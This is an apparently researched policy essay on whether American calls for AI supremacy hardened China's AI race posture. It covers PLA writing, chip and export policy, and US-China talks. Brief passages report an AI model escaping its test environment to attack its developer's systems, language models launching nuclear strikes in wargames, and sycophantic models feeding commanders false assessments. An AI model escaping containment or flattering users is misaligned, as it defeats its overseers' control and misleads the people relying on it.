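The articles can't be replies to the American laboratory leaders, because the sample ends in 2022, two years before Aschenbrenner and Amodei published their calls for superiority. Nearly all of it also predates ChatGPT. The sample shows that Chinese military writers were already anxious about an American lead before those calls, but not whether the calls made them more anxious. According to the study, open articles do not represent the military's official stance. The search would also miss an article whose title used only the standard Chinese phrase for war shaped by AI, 智能化战争, because that phrase does not contain the word 军事.

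### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers use a phrase that English translators render as "intelligentized warfare". Intelligentization is the last of three steps that Xi set out in 2020 for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The first, mechanization, means acquiring modern weapons in large numbers. The second, informatization, means connecting them and turning what they detect into data. Intelligentization adds AI to manage the data, speed up decisions and let weapons act with less human direction. The aim is a "world-class" military by mid-century, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of more than 100 Chinese journal and news articles from January 2024 to July 2025.

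Much Chinese military writing on AI is about "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Two writers from an air defence brigade in the command that faces Taiwan described a system that works like a delivery app. Commanders issue a live list of targets, and software compares the available weapons, assigns each strike and coordinates the fire. Other researchers work on swarms of drones that divide up tasks among themselves, or on predicting when equipment will fail.

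Iida (2020), in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a Japanese defence institute study, found that PLA writers expected unmanned weapons to do most of the fighting while people moved to the rear, and expected commanders and AI to make decisions together. The PLA has an institutional reason to want such help, because it has long complained of "five incapables", its term for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, nonetheless insists that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that this promise can be kept.

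### A sudden advantage or a gradual one?

Among the 140 articles, the strongest statement about falling behind came from Hu Xiaofeng, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University. He wrote in 2016 that an army could catch up in mechanization by updating its equipment, and could take its time catching up in informatization. But he warned that an army that fell behind in intelligentization might never catch up, "because war may not give you time".

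The same fear appeared ten years later in a *PLA Daily* commentary by Zhang Xicheng (2026), *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, published on 25 November 2026. It compares military AI to a quiz question that goes to whoever answers first. Zhang writes that China must compete with its rivals for time, opportunity and priority, because an army that falls even slightly behind will find it very hard to overtake later.

This resembles Amodei's worry about a lead that nobody can close, but Amodei expects AI to build better AI, whereas Zhang complains of data that does not flow between units, commanders who use new equipment in old ways, and a shortage of people who understand both algorithms and tactics. An army falls behind in these areas over years of training and procurement. Most writers who fear American superiority seem to expect it to grow gradually and then become permanent.

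Some civilian scholars doubted that AI would upset the balance. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, argued that existing AI was a tool for processing data by explicit rules. They expected it to make networked forces more effective and strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence, but leave nuclear deterrence intact. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, later predicted that a leading state could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces. Jia and Wang wrote before the large language models that prompted his forecast.

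American wars have since given the PLA newer examples. Liu Zhen reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that *PLA Daily* called the US-Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point". The newspaper said forces had for the first time used AI throughout the cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results, and urged the PLA to speed up. The argument is still about better planning and targeting, which China could hope to match by working faster.

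### What they think the lead is for

In a 2024 article that Wang and colleagues quote, three researchers gave one explanation of how military AI would serve American ambitions. They wrote that once an unnamed "hegemonic country" deploys autonomous weapons widely, fewer things will deter it from intervening in other regions, presumably because a government risks fewer of its own soldiers' lives when it sends machines. The argument does not depend on superintelligence or a decisive lead, and it would apply equally to a Chinese government considering an attack on Taiwan.

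Chinese military writers discuss American companies when those companies work with the US armed forces. Wang and colleagues report that in February 2025, after Google loosened its restrictions on military uses of its AI, an official PLA social media account warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". The PLA had more reason to respond to Google, which had changed a policy, than to Amodei, who had written an essay.

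Civilian security scholars describe the American motive more bluntly. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) write in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* that Washington is putting AI into its weapons, and letting it spread to nuclear systems, to preserve its military advantage and hegemony. They fear that this will make a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely and start an arms race. Yet they first recommend that China greatly increase its own capacity for intelligentized combat, and then turn to international rules and cooperation with Washington. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, expect American changes to push other states into making their own, and advise China to prepare.

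### Artificial general intelligence in *PLA Daily*

The main exception to the gradual view is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), which *PLA Daily* published on 21 January 2025. Co-author Hu Xiaofeng is the major general who designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Rong and Hu reject the common view that AI only improves existing weapons. They argue that AGI would be far more disruptive because it would speed up scientific progress itself.

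Rong and Hu then ask whether AGI would prevent war. Better predictions might reduce miscalculation, they write, but could also make leaders overconfident. If AGI favours the attacker, the best defence may be to strike first. A state that refuses to let AGI fire weapons loses much of the deterrent effect, they argue, while one that allows it entrusts human lives to a machine. They cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on how hard it is to control something more intelligent than oneself, and a wargaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. They conclude that China must learn to cooperate with AGI and guard against "an adversary's AGI surprise strike".

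That phrase comes closest to the sudden, decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner described. But Rong and Hu do not explain how such a strike would work or discuss AI that designs its own successors. They never name the United States as the adversary, and they do not mention Amodei's entente essay, which appeared three months before their article.

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", the ordinary kind that a factory might install. Rong and Hu give the Chinese term once and then use the English letters "AGI", which makes their meaning clear, but policy documents are often less clear. The article's translator criticizes Matthew Johnson, a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation, for relying heavily on the ambiguous term when he argued that AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy.

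The translator found no follow-up to the article and says PLA writers turned to practical matters such as deploying DeepSeek's models. The RAND review also found that they gave little attention to uncontrolled AI or escalation. It suggests that PLA researchers may not be interested, may discuss such risks only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilian specialists. But the subject is not taboo. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, read about 370 articles on military theory from *PLA Daily* in 2023 and found warnings about both loss of human control and unintended escalation. The findings may differ because RAND drew heavily on technical journals.

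More recent articles mostly discuss the risks and uses of present systems. In June 2026 *PLA Daily* warned of a "severe threat" from models that alter facts to suit a user's biases, according to Liu Zhen (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. A commander who favours an attack could get a falsely encouraging assessment. On 3 November the newspaper's *浅析AI赋能机理* described AI as improving each stage of an operation, the view Rong and Hu had called inadequate. Two weeks later Li Shuwu (2026), in *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用*, proposed using simulations and databases to turn military theory into practice. These examples give no sign that *PLA Daily* has prepared its readers for a race to superintelligence, though they do not show what the high command believes about AGI.

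### What China says officially

Xinhua (2021) reported that China submitted its first proposal on regulating military AI on 13 December 2021, at a conference in Geneva on the treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. In its position paper, the Foreign Ministry asks countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage", says people should be able to suspend AI weapons at any time, and opposes the premature use of technology that may have serious consequences.

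The request would still allow many new weapons. The same paper accepts that countries will develop "advanced weapon systems" and strengthen their "legitimate defense capabilities", and it doesn't define an "absolute" advantage. The Next Web's *China’s new AI policy doesn’t prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the paper "gibberish", which is unfair to its fairly specific demands about human control, but the headline is correct. Beijing repeated the request, adding the words "through AI", in an April 2025 submission to the UN, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025).

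China's latest arms control white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), is more accusatory, saying that "a certain country seeks absolute strategic superiority by constantly expanding its armaments". The country is clearly the United States, and UTS (2025), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, identifies it as such. But the sentence concerns armaments in general and comes from the opening survey of world security. The section on military AI says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". It accuses no country, by name or description, of seeking superiority, and does not repeat the request about absolute advantage.

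China has been less willing to sign other countries' texts. It endorsed the declaration of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), at The Hague in 2023, but not that of the second, in Seoul in 2024. Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that both China and the United States declined to sign at the third, in Spain in February 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI* reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed initially. REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 signatories, still fewer than the more than 60 that RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, counted for Seoul. Pakistan, one of China's closest partners, signed in Spain. China's refusal may reflect a preference for the UN, where it helps to set the agenda, but that does not explain why it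 signed at The Hague.

### How the words compare with China's programmes

On 30 July 2026 Xi told a Politburo study session that the PLA should expand its use of unmanned intelligent technologies and "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). The armed forces had already reorganised for this work, creating an Information Support Force in April 2024 to run their networks. In September 2025 they showed unmanned units at a parade in Beijing. In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing swarms in which one operator controls more than 200 drones.

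The Chinese military also wants the chips that Amodei would keep from it. At least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), which retold a Bloomberg report. According to the same account, Major General Zhu, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, called in a leading military journal for algorithms to draw up the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. That could be compatible with the human control Beijing calls for abroad, but only if a commander has time to understand a decision and stop it.

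None of this proves that China seeks an absolute advantage. Its declared goal of a world-class force by mid-century is consistent with seeking only to match the United States. Chai and Hsieh wrote in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (2024) that AI gave China a chance to narrow the "generational gap" with American forces, but that China would remain behind in the short term. They work for a Taiwanese defence institute, which has little reason to play down the PLA. RAND quotes a Chinese military professor, Fu Wanjuan, who wrote of "creating a new generational gap" with developed countries' armed forces. This single translated phrase suggests a bid for superiority, but it is thin evidence of one because the gap in other Chinese texts is usually one that China fears.

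China's progress is also uncertain. RAND found many reports of units using AI in warehouses and training, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions. Nouwens (2025) concludes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI. A Chinese promise not to seek absolute advantage would therefore be hard to verify.

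The white paper's denial of an arms race is harder to defend. Immediately afterwards, it says that China "advances its military intelligence" in line with "global military revolution trends". "Military intelligence" presumably means intelligentization, since the passage is about AI. Beijing could argue that modernising to keep up with others is different from racing them. But Zhang's commentary in *PLA Daily*, published almost exactly a year later, told officers that they had no choice but to race to be first, which the white paper says China will never do. Zhang was exhorting soldiers and did not set policy, but *PLA Daily* is the military's own newspaper.

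## Does the rhetoric harden Beijing's race posture?

Since 2024 Beijing has hardened its race posture by stepping up efforts to make its own chips and by restricting where Chinese AI technology and the people who build it may go. American export controls, China's commercial success and the arrival of models that can hack computer systems explain most of the change better than American essays do. Rhetoric probably mattered too, but the best-documented case is an American official's remark about chip sales, rather than an essay.

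A government's race posture is the degree to which it treats AI as a contest to win. Outsiders can judge it by four signs: whether the state sets out to build general or superhuman AI, what it spends on chips and self-reliance, whether it restricts the release of models or the movement of staff, and whether it refuses limits on its own AI. Angrier statements from ministries do not count, because ministries can issue them without any change in policy.

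### The position before October 2024

Chinese leaders were treating AI as a contest seven years before Amodei proposed the entente strategy. The State Council's July 2017 plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, says in the New York Times podcast interview *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026) that AlphaGo's victory at Go and later the release of ChatGPT made Beijing anxious about falling behind. These technical demonstrations caused alarm without any American calling for supremacy.

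The drive for self-reliance in chips is older than the AI plan. In 2014 the government set up a national semiconductor fund of about 139 billion yuan. It added a second of about 204 billion in 2019, the year Washington restricted sales to Huawei, and a third of 344 billion, slightly more than the first two combined, in May 2024. The third fund came days before Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness* and five months before Amodei's essay, so it can't have been a response to either, but the American chip rules of 2022 and 2023 can explain it.

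Beijing had also shown some interest in general AI. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and to guard against the risks.

Beijing also already had restrictions on technology and people. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was trying to force the sale of TikTok, it added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled exports. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI committed the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Nuclear scientists, important university researchers and the heads of state companies already faced limits on foreign travel, according to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

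On limits to AI itself, China signed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023 but declined to endorse the Seoul declaration on military AI in September 2024, a month before Amodei's essay was published.

### Goals and chips since then

The state's declared goals have changed least. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for a focus on applications and for self-reliance in AI, with a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software. In August the State Council's "AI Plus" plan set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, which measure how widely people use AI rather than how intelligent it becomes.

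The five-year plan that China's legislature approved in March 2026 binds government bodies across the country. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, says the plan organises AI policy around domestic capacity and the use of AI throughout the economy. None of these documents gives a date for reaching AGI or superintelligence. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk finds the themes of Beijing's main speeches and papers on AI "pretty remarkably consistent" since about 2022, apart from a growing interest in safety.

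Spending on self-reliance has kept rising. In January 2025 the government set up a separate AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan. Jernite and colleagues describe how this fund and state-owned companies put money into model developers and computing centres.

Beijing has also turned down American chips. It discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 in 2025, and after Washington agreed that December to let Nvidia sell China the better H200, the Chinese government made companies seek approval before buying the chip. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, cites remarks by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had sold no H200s in China by spring 2026. Graylin adds that Chinese officials pressed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them.

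Refusing foreign chips slows China's industry now but makes it less dependent later. This hardening fits a government preparing for a long contest better than one that thinks the contest will end in two years.

### Restrictions on people and models

The sharpest change came in 2026, beginning with restrictions on foreign travel. Bloomberg reported in May that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, retelling a later Bloomberg report, dates the practice from the start of the year. State Council rules that took effect on 15 September let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country for breaking export control rules in a way that could endanger China's industrial or technological security.

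Newtalk, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported that by the end of September officials were telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips. The sources said it was not a general travel ban. It is unclear how many families it covers.

Restrictions on models came later and are looser. At meetings in July with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, Chinese officials discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They also discussed tougher penalties for the theft of AI technology.

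On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps find software weaknesses, Xinhua reported. It would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

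The exemptions are broad. Companies that publish a controlled model as open source would get a licence automatically, and technology already in the public domain would need none. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as exporting it, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not. Anthropic complains of a similar gap in the American chip controls.

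Temporary registration rules took effect immediately. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered models for open release and overseas licensing, according to a CCTV-affiliated account quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The government cleared two of the country's best-known developers within a week, so it probably does not intend to close China's models.

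The Commerce Ministry also promised to ease exports for joint training and technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. This offer is closer to Amodei's "carrot" than anything in Beijing's earlier proposals. Membership still carries no political conditions, but countries outside the organisation now have a reason to join.

The companies have themselves begun to restrict what they release. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (*Global Times*, 8 December) that MiniMax's new M4 model, in testing, broke published cryptographic schemes that nobody was known to have broken, found serious flaws in widely used software, and escaped its test environment to attack the company's own systems. MiniMax removed some of these abilities from the public version and offered them only to a few approved research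 institutions in China. At about the same time, DeepSeek published a risk policy with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models.

### Has Beijing become less willing to accept limits?

There is little sign that the rhetoric has hardened Beijing's race posture. China signed the joint statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which the United States refused to sign. Both countries declined to sign the declaration on military AI in Spain a year later. Xi spoke of "loss of control" in July 2026, and Beijing agreed that year to government talks on AI. None of this commits China to stop at any level of capability, but China had made no such commitment before October 2024 either.

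In explaining the October draft, the ministry also cites the risk of losing control of AI and says the export controls will help keep it under human command. This claim warrants the same caution as American officials' claims that their chip rules are purely about security. A ban on exporting tools for writing malicious code serves safety, but a ban on exporting advanced chip designs would mainly protect an industry.

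### How American words could change Chinese policy

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Export controls are such a step, and their purpose is ambiguous. Washington might want to keep the best chips out of Chinese weapons, protect American companies, or gain a permanent advantage over China. Chinese officials can't observe American intentions directly, so they look for statements that narrow the possibilities. Amodei gave them several, including his hope that democratic intelligence services would weaken autocracies from within. An official who had thought the controls were meant to limit China's missiles could reasonably conclude that some supporters of the controls had larger aims.

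Calls for AI supremacy can harden Beijing's posture only if they change somebody's mind. Cai Cuihong and other Chinese scholars inferred from American policy alone that Washington meant to hold China back. A planner who already believed this would learn little from an essay calling for supremacy. He would learn more from evidence that the American side was divided or willing to accept limits.

American statements can also help Chinese officials, officers and executives who want money for AI. Liu Shaoshan quoted Microsoft's president when he called for a state fund for open-source work, and An Gang's forecast of a "100-meter sprint" would help anyone asking for a larger budget. Military writers, including many in the 140-article study, also argue for money this way, but they mostly cite Pentagon programmes and American wars. To persuade a finance ministry, the phrase "global dominance" in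 a White House plan is more useful than a chief executive's essay, and an actual American weapon is more useful than either. Advocates of racing would probably have found something to quote even if the laboratory heads had said nothing.

The effect on engineers could be more direct. Liu Shengyu wrote that he stays at DeepSeek partly because he distrusts Anthropic, and many readers applauded. Yet Chinese researchers have other reasons to work hard. Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk visited several laboratories, where researchers said they were devoted to open source because they felt indebted to the free software they had learned from. The travel rules also suggest that officials do not count on resentment of America to keep engineers at home.

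### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Nearly every Chinese step followed both a statement about superiority and something more concrete.

| Date | Chinese step | Nearest American statement | Other likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Third chip fund | None of the main texts yet | Tighter chip controls, October 2023 |
| January 2025 | AI investment fund | Amodei's entente essay, October 2024 | Further chip controls, December 2024 |
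| Summer 2025 | Pressure on companies not to buy the H20 | US plan, July 2025 | Fear of tracking or shutdown features |
| Early 2026 | Travel approval for private AI staff | Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Meta's purchase of Manus, December 2025 |
| July 2026 | Talks on limiting foreign access to models | Anthropic's *2028*, May 2026 | Release of Claude Mythos, April 2026 |
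| October 2026 | Draft export controls | Amodei's call for a slowdown, September 2026 | Threats of sanctions over distillation, July to September 2026 |

News reports give specific causes for two of the 2026 measures. Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, for $2 billion. The purchase increased officials' fear of losing technology and talent, according to InternetUA, and Beijing eventually forced Meta to undo the deal. The Straits Times links the July meetings to concern about American models such as Mythos.

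Chinese progress also influenced American rhetoric. Amodei wrote his essay on export controls in response to DeepSeek's R1, released nine days earlier. DeepSeek's success gave Americans a reason to demand a larger lead. It also gave Beijing a technology worth guarding and the confidence to go without some American chips. The fact that American rhetoric and Chinese restrictions grew together therefore does not show that one caused the other, since both resulted from DeepSeek's success.

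Beijing's response to looser chip controls offers limited evidence on this question. From July 2025 Washington relaxed its controls, first for the H20 and then for the H200, while it kept talking of dominance. Beijing kept up its drive for self-reliance and discouraged companies from buying the chips. If the controls alone had driven its policy, it should have eased that drive or at least let companies buy freely. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that regulators discouraged purchases of the H20 because Chinese leaders had taken offence at Lutnick, who had said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

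That is the clearest case of an American's words changing a Chinese decision, but the evidence comes from unnamed sources, and Lutnick was boasting about Chinese dependence, not American military superiority. Beijing also had other reasons. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk points out that China has gone without foreign goods before to build up its own industries, and that a government expecting slow progress in AI can accept doing so again. Lutnick may have strengthened a policy that officials already preferred.

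The second comparison comes from the October draft, which also covers 17 technologies in biomedicine and solar power. No prominent American has called for military superiority through solar power, so such rhetoric probably doesn't explain why solar technologies are included. The Commerce Ministry calls the revision routine and aimed at no particular country. It would be expected to say so, but the mix of industries supports part of that description. Beijing appears to be protecting technologies in which China is strong, which now include AI.

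### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark made the best-known argument that the entente strategy provokes China. In *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024), he wrote that if the West pursues the strategy, this "virtually guarantees that China will too", and both sides will then neglect safety in order to win. He called this a "suicide race" because he thinks engineers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. In his view, whichever country finished first would lose control of its AI, and everyone would suffer the consequences. The winner would therefore be no better off than the loser, unlike in an ordinary arms race.

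He proposed that each country instead push ahead with "tool AI", systems that people can control, under binding safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft. Companies could not develop AGI until they had shown, with numbers, that it was safe enough. He expected the United States and China to adopt such standards separately out of self-interest, as they had for drugs, and only then to harmonise them and press other countries to follow. The plan therefore needs little trust at the start, but both governments must believe that an uncontrolled AGI would be worse for them than a controlled one built by a rival.

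Tegmark claimed that China was virtually certain to follow, but he offered no evidence about Chinese decisions. Two years later Beijing has more chip factories and tighter borders, but it has not announced a programme to reach AGI first. The absence of an announced programme counts against his prediction and partly supports his advice, since the United States has less reason to rush if China isn't rushing.

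One reader replied that the argument depends on whether loss of control is more dangerous than a permanent authoritarian order. Someone who fears the authoritarian order more can accept everything Tegmark says about racing and still want the democracies to win. This probably describes the disagreement better than the word "delusion" in his title, because Amodei also takes the danger of losing control seriously.

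### Ding and the misperception spiral

Jeffrey Ding is concerned about the evidence on which both sides base their fears. He describes a "misperception spiral" in which each country misjudges the other's technology strategy. Such a spiral can reinforce itself when Chinese writers who believe that capital or faith in the singularity unites all Americans recommend a harder policy, Beijing adopts something like it, and Americans take the policy as proof that China was racing all along.

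In his reply to Anthropic's May 2026 paper, Ding listed seven assumptions he considered unfounded, including that only the next two years matter. Amodei's earlier forecast was for 2026 or 2027, and the new paper was about 2028. Ding joked in ChinAI that AGI had been two years away for as long as he had worked in the field. He argued that if AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, the controls may do more harm than good, because by then China will have better chips of its own and supply chains beyond US control.

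Ding also objected to the choice between a world led by democratic AI and one led by authoritarian AI. He wrote that the American and Chinese AI industries are too entangled to be divided that way. Perplexity, an American start-up, for example, lets its subscribers use a model from China's Moonshot. He compared the fear that Chinese AI will spread dictatorship to the earlier American hope that the internet would spread democracy, since both assume that a technology promotes a particular political system.

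His joke about timelines is less convincing now, given the acceleration Amodei described in September 2026 and what MiniMax's M4 can do. One of his readers had complained that he barely considered such an acceleration. But his point about evidence still holds, because Anthropic was asking Washington to act on a forecast of Chinese behaviour and had quoted its Chinese sources uncritically.

### Does a lead buy safety?

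Defenders of the American position reply that China was already competing. The 2017 plan and the chip funds support this claim. They also argue, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei both did, that an American lead gives time for safety work. Anthropic warns that a close race would discourage caution.

Ding doubts this. In a footnote he cites a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which teams race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. But the sentence he quotes is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead. On the size of the lead, the model supports Anthropic's position, with a condition that supports Tegmark's.

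In the model, two teams know how far apart they are. The leader's advantage, Δ, is measured on a scale where a rival could make up a lead of 1 by abandoning safety altogether. The leader's level of safety, *s*, runs from 0 to 1 and is also the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, where each team is as happy for the other to succeed as to succeed itself, to 1, where each regards the other's success as no better than a disaster.

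The first team to build a safe AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If the leader wins, the follower's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its expected payoff. It will do so whenever *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which means whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1.

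With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5. If enmity doubles to 0.8, the level falls to 0.25, and the leader would need twice the lead to restore it. A larger lead does allow more safety in this model, as Amodei says. But if talk of defeating the other side makes each side more afraid of the other's victory, it offsets some of that gain. The model omits a great deal. It assumes that the leader will use its advantage to improve safety, which nothing compels a company or a government to do, and that the follower wants to win the same race.

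Ross Douthat, who interviewed Chan for The New York Times, gave the hawks' argument that if superintelligence is two to six years away, a lead of three to six months over an authoritarian rival could be extremely important, and an American slowdown might lose it. Chan answered that nobody can know the timetable. But he would also keep the current chip controls, because a few months' lead lets American companies test their defences before a Chinese model can attack them. He thinks the race mentality makes Washington reckless about safety at home. His position shows that a government can restrict chips without announcing that it intends to win everything.

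### Is Beijing racing towards superintelligence?

Chan argued in May 2026 that Beijing was running several races at once, and that AGI was not the main one. Chinese companies want models that keep up with American ones, but they and the government also want models to be cheap to run, widely used and built into robots, cars and public services. The government hopes that automation will make up for a shrinking workforce. Chan said that some founders talk about AGI much as Americans do, while officials think of AI roughly as they once thought of the internet.

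Chan's main evidence is that Beijing held Chinese companies back from buying H200 chips, although they badly wanted them. He argues that a government racing for AGI would have bought as many as it could before Washington changed its mind. He also doubts that China could be hiding a Manhattan Project for AI, since the construction and power demand would be visible.

Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, agrees, and his argument also relies on the H200. He compares the situation to the stag hunt, a game theory problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch hares alone. In his account, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares, which are useful applications. The comparison has an important flaw, because an American company might well build superintelligence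 without Chinese help.

Beijing's decision to keep out the H200 is weaker evidence that it isn't racing than Chan and Graylin suggest. Chinese companies can rent American chips in foreign datacenters, so Beijing gave up only part of the chip's benefit. Officials may also have feared hidden tracking features, as they did with the H20, and a government in a hurry could share that fear. Observers looking for construction would find one enormous site more easily than work spread across many commercial datacenters. Douthat raised the possibility that Beijing seems uninterested in the race because American controls have kept it from competing. Chan guesses, though nobody can check, that Chinese officials would behave much the same if they had the best chips.

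Chan's description still fits most of what the state did in late 2026. The October draft makes open publication easy and leaves online services alone, which would be strange if Beijing thought that whoever held the best model would soon control the world. The industry doesn't look like a single national project either. Jernite and colleagues found that fifteen Chinese organisations and four American ones had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters on Hugging Face since the start of 2025. The count excludes closed models, including most of the leading American ones, but it shows how many Chinese laboratories are competing to build very large models.

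His description fits the companies less well than it did in May. A laboratory that builds a 2.7-trillion-parameter model and finds that it can break cryptography is working at the frontier, even if the government's plans focus on hospitals and factories. State funds have invested in some of these laboratories. MiniMax's decision to reserve M4's most dangerous skills for approved Chinese institutions also resembles Anthropic's programme of giving Mythos only to selected organisations. In July, ChinaTalk's staff had described something similar as one of three possible futures for Chinese AI. In another, which Schneider and two colleagues thought only 15 per cent likely, the state would take the best model for itself and partly nationalise the laboratory that made it.

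Schneider thought the Chinese view of AI as an ordinary technology might be right, or might be "three months away from being spectacularly wrong", and that the government could change course quickly if alarmed. The withheld M4 skills and the travel rules are consistent with the start of such a change. Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. The October draft contains a long list of controls and an equally long list of exemptions, so that conclusion still holds.

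### Which explanation fits best

China's goals for AGI have barely changed, though they should have changed most if American essays were the main cause of a harder posture in Beijing. Aschenbrenner and Amodei wrote about superintelligence and a lead that nobody could close, and if Beijing had been following them, it would have set out to get there first. Chinese spending on chips has grown a great deal, but the growth began in 2014 and sped up as American controls became stricter. Restrictions on people and models tightened suddenly in 2026, after Meta had bought a Chinese-founded company and Mythos had shown what a model could do to computer systems. China's willingness to accept limits was low to begin with and has not clearly fallen.

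The evidence fits a government that responds mainly to what Washington does and to what the technology can do, and that takes American speeches as confirmation of what it already believes. That confirmation still makes American concessions less valuable, because officials who have heard a commerce secretary talk about addiction, or read about dominance in a White House plan, will suspect the motive behind an offer to sell chips. Beijing kept building its own chips when Washington eased export controls without toning down its language, and it would still build them if Washington toned down its language but kept the controls.

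## Has the rhetoric blocked cooperation on AI risk?

American calls for AI supremacy have not kept Beijing out of talks on AI risk. In September 2026, a little over two weeks after China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of pursuing technological hegemony, the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They did not agree on any limits on AI itself. President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

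### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified for Anthropic about its ban on Chinese-owned customers, co-led the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese diplomats objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness* three weeks after the meeting, so the two governments were arguing over the restrictions before the best-known calls for superiority appeared.

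The Biden administration never held a second round of AI talks with China. In July 2024 Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases Beijing was responding to US government actions. It does not appear to have cited an American essay on AI as a reason to refuse a meeting.

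On 16 November 2024, five weeks after Amodei proposed the entente strategy, Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their published summaries. An American official had publicly asked China and Russia for such a commitment that May. The commitment required little of China, since no government was proposing to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and neither side offered a way to verify it. Still, China agreed to a US request while the American argument for military superiority was new and much discussed.

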